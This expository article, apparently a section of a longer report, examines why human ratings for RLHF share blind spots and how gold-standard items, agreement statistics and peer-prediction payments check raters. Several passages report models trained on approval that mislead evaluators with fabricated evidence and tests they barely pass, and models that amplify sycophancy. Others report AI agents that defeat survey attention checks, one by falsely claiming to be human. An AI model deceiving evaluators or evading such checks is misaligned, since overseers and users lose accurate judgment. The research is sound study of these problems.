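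This does harm when the earlier judgment was wrong. In the code example, 82% of reviewers miss a timing error. Suppose the qualifying test includes a change with such an error, and the answer key calls the change good because the developer's own staff missed it. The 18% of applicants who spot the error will be marked wrong on that question. If one wrong answer disqualifies an applicant, the company will hire only people who missed the error. Hiring more people through the same test would not help, but asking failed applicants to explain their answers might.

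Even without such a test, raters often have similar backgrounds. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites one study in which raters' beliefs and identities influenced what they labelled as toxic language, and another in which language datasets and models disproportionately matched the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. A larger panel from the same background helps if the company wants to measure more precisely what people of that background think, but it's a poor way to find out whether a phrase is an insult in a dialect that none of them speaks.

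Raters can also share a false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that a rater with the same misconception as the user will tend to prefer the answer that endorses it. They conjecture that the problem is worst when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because the same belief then affects both the prompt and the ratings. A separate rater should be less likely to share the misconception, unless most people hold it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

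In forecasting, a neighbouring field, earlier work cited in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) typically puts the correlation between people's errors at roughly 0.1 to 0.3. At those correlations, even an unlimited number of forecasters is equivalent to only three to ten independent ones.

### Time, pay and distress

People in a hurry tend to take the same shortcuts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of nearly 4,000 words (some 5,000 tokens), which an ordinary reader would need about 15 minutes to read. Students who had ten minutes to judge a computer program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it and avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers, so nearly all of them would miss a bug that appears only with such numbers.

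Wen and colleagues also reported that the students' judgments of the programs had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program worked, and 0.63 with one another's. If only the truth had linked two students' judgments, the correlation between them would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The students agreed far more than their accuracy can explain, which shows that their errors overlapped.

More raters with the same ten minutes would therefore help little. Spending more time on fewer items, or dividing the checking among the raters, would be better.

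More pay probably reduces carelessness, but the bonus in Laux and colleagues' experiment had a small effect. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct judgments, and they still made many mistakes. A company that doesn't know the right answers might instead pay raters for agreeing with one another, which would reward them for guessing what the others will say.

Distress is a more speculative cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters' state while working, including mood, attention and strain, can affect which answers they prefer. Someone who spends weeks reading about abuse and suicide might favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over answers that move on to practical help. If 20% of ratings came from people in such a state, and it raised their chance of preferring the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the overall preference would shift by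 the product of the two, from 50% to 53%.

Adding more raters doesn't reduce the three-point shift, because distress biases the affected raters in the same direction. Shared conditions also make a group of raters less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Each group then provides about as much information as 9.6 independent raters, and the whole workforce about as much as 48. All of these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

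No data yet confirm the hypothesis. It rests on evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, and there is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that the more distressing material raters have seen, the more they will prefer validating answers. Only a company with records of individual raters can test this.

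A proposed audit for outsiders tests model outputs on 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. The auditor measures features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much of it offers practical help. If the hypothesis is right, unusually strong validation will appear on the distressing prompts but not on the neutral ones.

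The planned pilot study would compare three versions of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, to check that the measurements are reliable. It cannot show that raters' distress caused anything, because OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu's training, and human raters' moods could have affected Tulu only through GPT-4o. A company that keeps timestamps and rater identities could run a better test on data it already has. If preferences stay stable over time after adjusting for changes in topics, models and guidelines, the hypothesis looks much weaker. Breaks, counselling and limits on exposure are worth providing whatever the result.

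### Confidence, length and detail

Raters who cannot check an answer have to judge it by how it looks. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering to their views. Every rater sees the same confident tone, so adding raters will not correct this bias.

Specific detail may be the most misleading cue for raters, because it usually does indicate care. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training made the models as much as 51% more persuasive, and better prompts as much as 27%. Both worked by getting the models to use more information in their arguments, and where they increased persuasiveness, they also reduced accuracy.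 Some of the models were trained specifically to persuade, and the experiments measured changes of opinion, not ratings. Still, a rater who favors the answer with the most factual detail would be rewarding much the same thing.

One remedy is to ask for the rating later, when the rater knows how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (2025) tested this in 10 shopping scenarios with 200 people. People's ratings straight after the conversation had no significant correlation with how useful the help really was when the assistant was trained on immediate feedback, but they did when it was trained on feedback given with hindsight. Training with hindsight also made the help more useful, and it required no waiting because the researchers simulated the later outcome. Delayed rating should suit purchases and computer programs, where mistakes soon show, better than career advice.

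### Asking the same AI assistant

Two raters who paste a question into the same AI assistant and copy its verdict have contributed one judgment between them. It's unclear how often this happens, but evidence from similar kinds of work gives reason for concern. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written responses from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses, and the proportion was higher among the most experienced. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey. The paper also cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used them for open-ended questions.

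These figures are about writing, and raters who only choose between two answers may have less reason to use an assistant. Those who did would be harder to catch, because the signs the researchers noticed most often were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work, and a choice between two answers has no writing style to check.

Suppose that each rater working alone is wrong on 20% of items, independently of the others, and the assistant is wrong on 10%. If 34% of raters copy the assistant, the average rater's error rate falls to 16.6%. But the error rate of a five-person majority vote rises from 5.8% to 6.2%, because the copiers all make the same mistakes. On a very large panel, the majority can still be right when the assistant is wrong if fewer than 37.5% of raters copy it. Above that threshold, the majority is wrong on every item that the assistant gets wrong. The published estimates of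 AI use fall on both sides of this threshold, although not everyone who uses an assistant copies it blindly.

It would help if raters used different assistants, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Raters who switch to the best available assistants may therefore be converging on the same mistakes. The paper also cites Goel and others (2025), who found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

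Later results are similar. Spiro asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the usual formula, three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right.

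The same problem affects raters who use an assistant to grade another model. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared. The community's forecasts moved in the models' direction, but no more than one would expect from people learning more about the outcome. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them, while raters paid by the item have more.

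Bans on raters using AI are hard to enforce. Researchers have tried warnings, disabling copy and paste, and showing prompts as images, and Velutharambath and colleagues report that such measures can reduce the use of AI without eliminating it. A company could instead run the assistant itself, count its verdict as one vote, and ask raters to answer before they see that verdict. Raters who still consulted an assistant privately would add nothing new, but the company would know the assistant's verdict and could look for raters who always agreed with it.

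### Outputs trained to win approval

All these causes would exist even if the model had never been trained on human ratings. RLHF adds another, because it trains the model to produce whatever raters approve. Wen and colleagues tested whether this makes the outputs harder to judge. They used RLHF on two fairly small models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. Then 35 freelancers judged the answers and ten students judged the programs, without knowing whether each came from before or after the training.

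For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

| Task and reward model | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
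| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. With the specific reward model, people were wrong on 58.5% of questions with two options, which is worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people could not have caused this. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't making less effort.

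The trained question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied on their few simple tests, which its faulty programs passed. The model had been rewarded for programs that passed the two simplest tests available, which Wen and colleagues had chosen to imitate what people check.

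The figures also affect whether adding raters helps. If a wrong answer independently fools each rater 41% of the time, it fools a majority of five 33% of the time, so the panel does better than a single rater. At 65.1%, it fools the majority 77% of the time, so the panel does worse.

Researchers disagree about how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of it may come from serious bugs. The reward models never saw each question's passage, so they could only reward answers for sounding right. The question-answering model saw too little of the passage to work out the answer in 86–88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using a newer language model and full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas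 it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup.

They did not repeat the human judgments, the training with the specific reward model, or the training on programs, where about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short. Wen and colleagues say they left the information out deliberately, since real raters often cannot read long sources either. That seems true of some rating work, but the paper presented its setup as standard practice. The experiment is better evidence about training on the approval of raters who cannot check the answers than about RLHF in general.

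### How optimisation enlarges a shared blind spot

The mechanism does not depend on Wen and colleagues' experiment. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(β × r), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours higher-reward answers, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

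Suppose an untrained model answers a kind of question correctly 60% of the time, gives an obviously wrong answer 38% of the time, and gives a convincing wrong answer 2% of the time. Raters' judgments have taught the reward model to give these a reward of 1, 0 and 1.5. Training then changes the mix of answers:

| Training pressure (β) | Right | Obviously wrong | Convincingly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
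| 0 (untrained) | 60.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 77.6% | 18.1% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 85.0% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 79.5% | 0.9% | 19.6% |
| 8 | 35.5% | 0.0% | 64.5% |

Training helps at first because it removes the errors that raters can see. But stronger training shifts the model towards the rare answers that raters wrongly prefer. If a company asked the same raters to count errors, the measured error rate would fall from 38% to zero, while the true error rate would fall from 40% to 15% and then rise to about 65%.

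Even a slight shared preference can grow this way. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, a 53% preference for comforting answers gives those answers a reward advantage of only 0.12. With a β of 10, that advantage more than triples their odds against the alternative.

Shapira and colleagues prove that gentle training makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often if agreeing answers earn higher rewards on average than correcting ones. Raters might prefer agreement in most comparisons without causing this. If 55% of them preferred the agreeing answer in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% did in the tenth, the average reward would still favour correction. The effect is also tiny if the model almost never agreed with the false belief before training, because training multiplies the existing rate of agreement.

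To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a hint of a wrong belief, such as a user suggesting an incorrect answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the model agree with false beliefs more often on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and correct them more often on the rest.

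The proofs assume an unlimited supply of human comparisons, so more raters of the same kind would not remove the effect. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making this behavior worse. They have not yet tried it in training. It requires reliably detecting both the false belief and the agreement, and training could produce answers that fool the detector too.

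Where possible, it's better to keep the blind spot out of the reward. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, the models' wrong answers fooled people far less often. A company can do the same for programs by running thorough tests. For outputs it can't check so directly, it could give a few raters much more time with the highest-scoring ones, where convincing mistakes collect.

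## Testing raters with known answers and with each other

Coyne lists gold-standard items and comparisons between raters among the ways that RLHF designers validate ratings. Both methods catch careless raters fairly well, but neither is much good at catching a mistake that most raters and most staff would make.

### Gold-standard items

Appen, which runs rating jobs for clients, calls its gold-standard items "test questions". Its *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 per job. The person running the job picks real items from the dataset, sets the correct answers, and explains each one using the guidelines. The test questions should look exactly like the rest of the work. They should also have a balanced mix of answers, so that a rater who always clicks "yes" scores badly. If a question is partly a matter of taste, the writer can accept more than one answer.

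Raters first take a quiz made up only of these items, then meet more of them during the job. In the older version of the system that Appen's *Quality Management* describes, every page of five to ten items contained one, and raters did not know which. Raters who get one wrong normally see the right answer and the explanation, so the items also train them. If a rater's accuracy falls below the pass mark, Appen removes them from the job, discards their answers and has someone else redo the work. Raters can contest an item they think is unfair. If the client then corrects or withdraws it, Appen updates the scores of everyone who got it wrong, and raters who had failed because of it can return.

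Some teams also inspect finished work. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), whose raters judged videos, researchers checked a random 20% of each batch and gave the whole batch to a different rater if more than 10% of the checked answers were wrong. This checks items that nobody chose as a test, but it needs an inspector who is more accurate than the rater. It can also miss bad batches. If 15 answers in a batch of 100 are wrong, a check of 20 will pass the batch about 38% of the time.

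AI developers disclose little about how they test raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Meta's account of testing the people who wrote sample answers on their reading and writing skills and their agreement with its guidelines on quality and sensitive topics. It's unclear whether the people who compared outputs took the same tests.

### What 50 items can measure

If a rater is right on a proportion p of all items, their score on n gold-standard items has a standard error of

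√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rater who is 80% accurate and sees 50 items, the standard error of the score is 0.057. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 11 points, of the rater's true accuracy. A rater who scores 80% could easily have a true accuracy of 70% or 90%. Narrowing the margin to three points takes about 700 items.

On a 50-item test with a 70% pass mark, about 3% of raters whose true accuracy is 80% will fail by chance, and 28% of those whose true accuracy is 65% will pass. With ten items and the same pass mark, 12% of raters who are 80% accurate will fail, and 38% of those who are 60% accurate will pass.

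Gold-standard items are nearly useless against deliberate abuse. A rater who slips 500 corrupted comparisons into 20,000 honest ones loses at most 2.5 points of accuracy, which is well inside the margin. If the corruption depends on a trigger that no gold-standard item contains, the rater's score doesn't fall.

Comparisons between two chatbot answers raise another problem, because many have no clearly correct answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) suggests using the pairs where an existing reward model is most certain which answer people will prefer. In most of the six datasets examined, the model's predictions matched people's choices on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. The researchers then tested 90 raters on Prolific, using some known-answer items chosen this way and others that simply told the rater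 which option to select. Raters who got all the known-answer items right were more accurate on the rest of the work than raters who missed any, and the gap was larger when the items were the chosen pairs, which looked like ordinary work.

Test items with obvious answers expose people who click at random, but probably don't separate skilled raters from merely attentive ones. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that good workers did significantly better than poor ones on relatively hard tasks, but hardly differed from them on easy ones.

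Liu and colleagues also analyse raters who adjust their effort to the test. Raters who expect to pass comfortably can relax until they are only just likely to pass. In ordinary statistics, the role of luck in a pass-or-fail test shrinks exponentially as the test gets longer. With these raters, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the length of the test, so a test four times as long reduces it to slightly less than half.

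### Agreement between raters

In an overlap check, several raters judge the same items and the company compares their answers. Take two code reviewers with the error rates used earlier. Each misses 82% of timing errors and 2% of other defects, and wrongly rejects 5% of good changes. On 1,000 changes, including ten timing errors and 90 other defects, their verdicts would typically look like this:

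| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 819 | 46 | 865 |
| First reviewer rejects | 46 | 89 | 135 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

The reviewers agree on 90.8% of the changes, but much of that is chance, because both accept most of what they see. Two people who accepted 86.5% of changes at random would agree 0.865² + 0.135² = 76.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

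kappa = (0.908 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is very common. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives an example in which 95% of items belong to one category. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so two raters who agree on 90% of items agree less often than chance would predict. When raters choose between two answers shown in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so agreement on 75% of pairs gives a kappa of 0.5.

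Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the table, alpha is 1 − 0.092/0.234, which is again 0.61. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped items, and it can treat a disagreement between four stars and five as smaller than one between one star and five.

Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, report that researchers in computational linguistics commonly treat an agreement score of 0.8 as a guarantee of good data and 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable. They show this is unsafe. A model can learn well from labels with low agreement if the disagreements look like random noise, but if they follow a pattern, the model learns the pattern too, and its test results look better than they should.

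High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In the table, the 819 changes that both reviewers accepted include about seven timing errors. These errors barely affect kappa, which would be 0.61 whether half of the reviewers could spot timing errors or none could. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Low agreement is ambiguous too, since raters can have good reasons to differ.

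A sensible use of these statistics is to decide whose work to examine. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) used each rater's agreement with others and time spent per story to find unusual raters, graded their work by hand, and replaced about 360 responses from those who failed.

Removing raters can change the results a great deal, so choosing whom to remove is an important judgment. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters whose answers were least consistent. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters clearly weren't just adding random noise, though this doesn't show which verdicts were right.

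### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A company can also estimate each rater's accuracy using only the answers that several raters give to the same questions. Dawid and Skene devised the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), originally for medical records, where clinicians may disagree and nobody knows the patient's true condition.

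*DAiSEE* (2016), which labelled video clips of people's emotional states, describes the method in four steps. Researchers first guess the correct label for each item from the raters' answers, for example by majority vote. They treat those guesses as true and calculate how often each rater makes each kind of error. They then estimate the labels again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates, and repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

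The third step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose 10% of code changes are defective. One reviewer rejects 90% of defective changes and 2% of good ones. Two weaker reviewers each reject 50% of defective changes and 20% of good ones. If the strong reviewer rejects a change and the weak ones accept it, the two possibilities have these relative weights:

defective: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0225

good: 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.0115

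The change is therefore defective with probability 0.0225 / 0.0340, or about 66%, even though the majority accepted it. This calculation improves on counting votes when raters differ in skill and their errors are unrelated.

The method must assume that raters are right more often than not, because otherwise the data would fit equally well with every label reversed. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes software that starts from a weak assumption that each rater is right about 60% of the time. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the original method "a popularity contest for labels".

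According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the key assumption is that raters' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. When they aren't, the procedure can rank the best rater last. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe review the same 1,000 changes, which include 90 ordinary defects and ten timing errors. Ana judges every change correctly. Ben and Chloe do too, except that they both miss all ten timing errors. The majority vote labels those ten changes good, so the second step counts Ana as having wrongly rejected ten of 910 good changes, and Ben and Chloe as having made no mistakes. Recalculating the labels with these error rates changes nothing, so the procedure ends there. The estimates also fit the data perfectly, so checking the model's fit wouldn't reveal the error.

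Copying causes a related error. If an AI assistant is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally common, the odds that its answer is right are 9 to 1. If two raters copy that answer, the method multiplies the odds to 81 to 1, giving nearly 99% confidence, though the second copy added no evidence.

Researchers have extended the method in several ways. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, which gives each rater an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

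1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

In its usual form, GLAD keeps easiness positive, so a competent rater's chance of being right never falls below one half, even on the hardest item. It therefore cannot represent items that most competent reviewers get wrong, such as a timing error.

Other methods try to estimate which raters make the same mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does this for AI judges, arguing that methods that assume the judges are independent count shared opinions too many times. Kohli cites another such method that cut errors in the combined labels by up to 25%.

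If nearly all raters make the same mistake, though, the correct answer has to come from outside the group. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find shared errors and choose a voting rule. The gain may be modest, since its selection procedure chose a plain majority vote on all eight further datasets. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) proves a stronger result, that a company can find high-quality items using a small number of its own judgments even if most raters collude against it. The proof requires some raters who match the company's judgment on average and make independent errors. It also takes the company's judgment as the standard, so the method can't correct a mistake that the company makes too.

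### Paying for informative agreement

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to make honest work the most profitable choice when nobody knows the answers. Paying two raters whenever they match doesn't achieve this, because if everyone accepts every code change, everyone gets paid, and nobody gains by being the only one to answer honestly. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls this the uninformative equilibrium and proposes paying nothing when the answers show this pattern.

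A better rule gives two raters a point if they agree on an item they both judged, and takes a point away if one rater's answer on a second item matches the other's answer on an unrelated third item. The two reviewers in the table agree on 90.8% of shared changes and would match on 76.6% of unrelated ones, so honest work scores an average of 0.142 points, which is the numerator of the kappa formula. If both always accept, they gain and lose a point every time and score zero.

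*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends this kind of rule to questions with more than two answers. It proves that no equilibrium pays more than honest reporting, and that raters who don't look at the items earn strictly less. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) describes a related approach that pays raters based on how much information one rater's answers give about another's.

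Reviewers could still collude. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that for a large class of these rules, honesty cannot pay more than a scheme in which everyone consistently swaps the labels. Reviewers who rejected every change they thought good and accepted every one they thought defective would still earn 0.142, though a company would soon notice.

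Scoring raters against each other might not catch those who use the same shortcut. The proofs assume that a rater learns only one thing about each item, but real items have other visible features. If two reviewers reject every change longer than 100 lines, and half the changes are longer than that, they always agree on shared changes and match on half of the unrelated ones. They earn 0.5 points, more than three times what honest reviewers earn. Raters can do this without coordinating. Two reviewers who copy the same AI assistant, which rejects 13.5% of changes, always agree on shared changes and match on 76.6% of unrelated ones. They earn 0.234 points, about 65% more than honest reviewers.

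It isn't clear how often people would do this. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) reports an experiment in which people answered truthfully more often for a fixed fee than under peer prediction. But the task took almost no effort, and nobody had told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium, so the experiment is weak evidence about raters tempted to rush. *Crowd & Prejudice* (2012) shows that, in theory, any of the methods it studied for spotting uninformed raters without gold-standard items can lead everyone to coordinate on labels unrelated to the truth. Mixing in a few gold-standard items makes that coordination riskier for the raters.

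### Defeating the checks

Raters can also identify gold-standard items by comparing notes. Suppose a job has 10,000 ordinary items, each judged by three people, and 100 gold-standard items. If 500 raters each judge 60 ordinary items and ten gold-standard ones, about 50 people see each gold-standard item. Among any 50 raters who compare notes, each gold-standard item will turn up about five times and no ordinary item more than three times, so an item seen by four or more of them must be a test.

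Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a system of this general kind, in which a browser plug-in shares information through a server. It coped with various kinds of randomisation and with gold-standard items generated by a program. In an experiment with data from a real platform, they found that workers spent more time on the flagged items without neglecting the others, so overall quality rose. Workers who set out to cheat might behave differently. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) also notes that small pools of gold-standard items lead to repeats, which workers flag.

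Appen shows each gold-standard item to a rater only once, and limits each rater's work based on how many of these items are available. The client can also hide the correct answers so that raters don't learn they have taken a test, but they then miss the training that the answers provide. These measures don't verify who is doing the work. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people buying and selling worker accounts on Facebook, and an account keeps its good test record when someone else takes it over.

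AI agents, which can operate a web page on their own, are a newer threat. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that answers surveys while imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. When told to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was an AI, it typed 17 every time. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) reports that the research firm CloudResearch and others have since confirmed that agents pass such checks as easily as typical participants.

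Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and confuses separate risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how common agents are. Zhang and colleagues tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests worked well, but ordinary attention checks did not. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% among the people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting text or looking up answers.

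Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who knew all the tests to build an agent to beat them. The final version was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Using such an agent would lose money on surveys like this one, but it might not on rating work, which can pay better and lets the same agent keep working for weeks. The most effective test looked for unnatural typing, so it doesn't help when the rater only clicks on the better of two answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detectors identified surveys completed by agents at close to chance. Combining four behavioural cues across all of a respondent's answers raised the chance of ranking an AI respondent as more suspicious than a human one from 61% to 75%, where 50% is guessing.

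Gold-standard items may not screen out undetected agents, because the agents' judgments are often good. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 400 pairs of answers from a standard benchmark, and they were 91–93% accurate. A rater who handed the work to any of them would easily clear a 70% or 80% pass mark. But the three models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. A company that kept only its highest-scoring raters could end up with many accounts that provide very few independent opinions.

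### Where the known answers come from

The people who write the answers to gold-standard items can make the same mistakes as the raters. If the company draws 50 of the 1,000 code changes at random, there is a 60% chance that none contains a timing error. If one does, the person writing the answer key may well miss the error, as in the earlier example of a qualifying test.

If the writer does know about timing errors and includes one with the right answer, most reviewers will miss it, some will contest it, and it will look like a bad question. Appen advises clients to review items that many raters miss. Its example is a tweet that the answer key called neutral and every rater called negative. The raters were right, so the client should change the key. But near-unanimous disagreement with the key looks the same when the raters are wrong. Appen also pauses the job automatically if too many raters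 miss or contest the items, and a client who wants the work to restart may well drop the question.

Choosing test items by a reward model's certainty creates a similar problem, because the model learned from raters' judgments. The model will be uncertain about items that divide raters, so the test will leave them out. It may also be confident in the wrong answer on items that nearly all raters get wrong.

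A company can avoid some of this by planting defects itself, since the person who inserts a bug doesn't have to find it. But that person will only plant the kinds of bug they have thought of.

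## Majority labels and the loss of disagreement

Raters who pass every test still disagree, and a company has to decide what to do with their conflicting answers. The usual method is a majority vote. If three of five raters call a comment harmful, the training data labels it harmful and does not show that two raters disagreed.

### The case for a single label

Some disagreement carries no information. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical answer very different scores, and concluded that the rater probably had no real preference in 25 of them. If such errors are independent, a majority vote removes most of them, which is the reasoning behind Condorcet's theorem.

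Training also needs a target. A comment filter learns by comparing its decisions with labels, and it must either remove each comment or leave it up. Many items have a right answer. If four raters say that a drug is safe in pregnancy and one says it isn't, the model should not learn that the drug is 80% safe.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) takes this view further with a method that estimates raters' reliability and the better of two answers together, much as Dawid and Skene's does. The method assumes there is one true preference, so a rater with unusual but settled values would look unreliable.

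### One dissenter in five

Suppose four raters accept a chatbot's answer and one rejects it. The dissenter may have clicked the wrong button, may hold values that the others don't share, or may have spotted a mistake that they missed. Each explanation predicts how often a panel of five will split:

| Why a rater might reject the answer | Nobody rejects | One rejects | Two or more reject |
|---|---|---|---|
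| Slip: each rater has a 5% chance of rejecting a good answer | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| Values: a fifth of all raters object to the answer | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| Missed mistake: each rater has a 20% chance of spotting it | 33% | 41% | 26% |

A panel's votes follow the same pattern whether a fifth of raters object to an answer or every rater has a one-in-five chance of spotting a mistake in it. Collecting more votes won't distinguish the two cases, but asking raters for their reasons will. "This is disrespectful to the dead" is an opinion, while "the daily limit is 4 grams, not 40" is a claim anyone can look up.

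More votes help rule out slips. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) cites an estimate that two random mistakes on the same item might be 100 times less likely than one, and therefore leaves out items with only three raters. The ratio depends on how careless the raters are. If each rater has a 5% chance of a slip, two slips among five raters are only about ten times less likely than one.

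In the code example, if five reviewers checked the same 1,000 changes, about 187 changes would get exactly one rejection. A majority vote would accept all of these, including about four that contain timing errors. A change with one rejection has a 2.2% chance of containing a timing error, compared with 0.5% for a change with none. Rereading all 187 would take about 46 readings for each timing error found, provided that the new reader could recognise one.

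### When the minority is right

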